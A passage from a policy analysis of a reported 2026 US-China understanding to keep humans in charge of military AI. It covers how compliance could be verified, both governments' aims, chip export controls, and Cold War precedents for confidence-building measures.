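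- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Firing one might break the first rule, unless switching the gun on counts as human involvement. But it would hardly be launching a major operation. An army could also satisfy the third rule but not the first, by launching an invasion on a general's orders and then letting software choose every target.

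VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Xinhua's account quotes Xi only as saying that AI should always remain under human control. An oral promise can bind a country under international law, but only if the country meant it to. A television interview with one side's finance minister is poor evidence of what the other side meant. A later government could easily deny that the agreement existed.

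Even with a written text, a breach would be hard to prove. Wreckage may show which weapon hit a building but not whether an officer approved the strike, and the attacker would hold the records that could show this. An officer's approval can also be a formality. If an AI system proposes 600 targets during a ten-hour shift, one officer has a minute to judge each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and the American armed forces have a similar incentive.

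TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. No public account mentions a penalty. The understanding could still help if it led the two militaries to compare their rules for human approval, since a commander who knows how the other side makes decisions is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

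### What do the two governments want?

Trump has fairly consistently opposed international limits on AI. At Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports, though he also called for care because the technology has "some bad elements". His account of what China wants has changed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* reports that by the day after the summit ended, he was saying that China wanted to "stop our progress".

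The Chinese texts do not support that accusation. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good" under human control. In Shenzhen he asked for more coordination on safety risks. He did not offer to slow China's development or publicly ask the United States to slow its own. Trump's suspicion, which Dodge and Hochberg share, may still be right, but coordination on accidents would not stop American companies from training larger models.

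American chip controls have continued alongside the talks. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that two Chinese ministries objected. China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The restrictions don't break any of the understandings on AI, because none of those understandings mentions chips, but they give Beijing something to bargain over if Washington wants its help with an AI incident.

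Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expects tariffs and the trade truce to be on the agenda.

### What should the dialogue do about verification?

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the US-China dialogue on AI should avoid verification. They recommend a modest exchange of technical methods, with no negotiation, on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. They would leave out export controls, policy on freely published models and Chinese access to American models. They also want senior officials to bring technical experts, because the 2024 talks in Geneva stalled.

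This would make the talks easier to sustain, since neither side would have to give anything up. But Daley's proposal for rivals to test monitoring methods together could fit within the same limits. American and Chinese engineers could test a network tap on an ordinary commercial server without promising to install one anywhere.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the deterrence proposal discussed earlier, has also called for a change of course. On 22 November he published an essay about the danger of losing control. VOA quotes him as opposing a "handover" of society to AI and calling on researchers to leave their "default path". The quoted passages discuss what developers should do and contain no plan for checking a rival. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.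 The United States could do this alone without Chinese inspectors, but it would have no assurance that China had stopped.

### Do confidence-building measures lead to binding limits?

The Cold War offers some support for the idea that they do. The superpowers agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than two months after they agreed on the hotline, and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in the same week as their first missile limits. But better relations may have produced both kinds of agreement, without either causing the other.

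The 1986 Stockholm agreement is better evidence. It required 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to give notice of large military exercises in Europe, and it let each demand inspections that the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union had never before accepted such inspections of its army. A year later it signed the INF Treaty, which allowed far more intrusive ones. Gorbachev's change of policy led to both agreements, but the first gave each side practical experience useful for the second.

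By contrast, agreements between India and Pakistan have not led to limits on their nuclear arsenals, and each country now has well over 100 warheads. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites under a promise not to attack them, and they kept doing so after fighting each other in May 2025. They also warn each other before testing ballistic missiles. Similarly, the Incidents at Sea Agreement did not lead to limits on the superpowers' navies.

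Critics go further and say that such measures replace real limits, because leaders can claim to have dealt with a danger while continuing to build. The seat-belt argument also applies here, since a government may take more risks with AI if it expects to explain away an accident. But to show that the AI channel has replaced a limit, critics would have to identify one that the two governments might otherwise have accepted. Trump rejects limits, and Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel reported by VOA that the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. For now, the realistic alternative to the channel is probably no agreement.

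That could change if a serious accident made voters demand limits. Leaders might then point to the channel as proof that they had already acted. But if the channel's staff had agreed by then on what counts as an incident and what evidence shows it was an accident, negotiators could use those definitions in a treaty.
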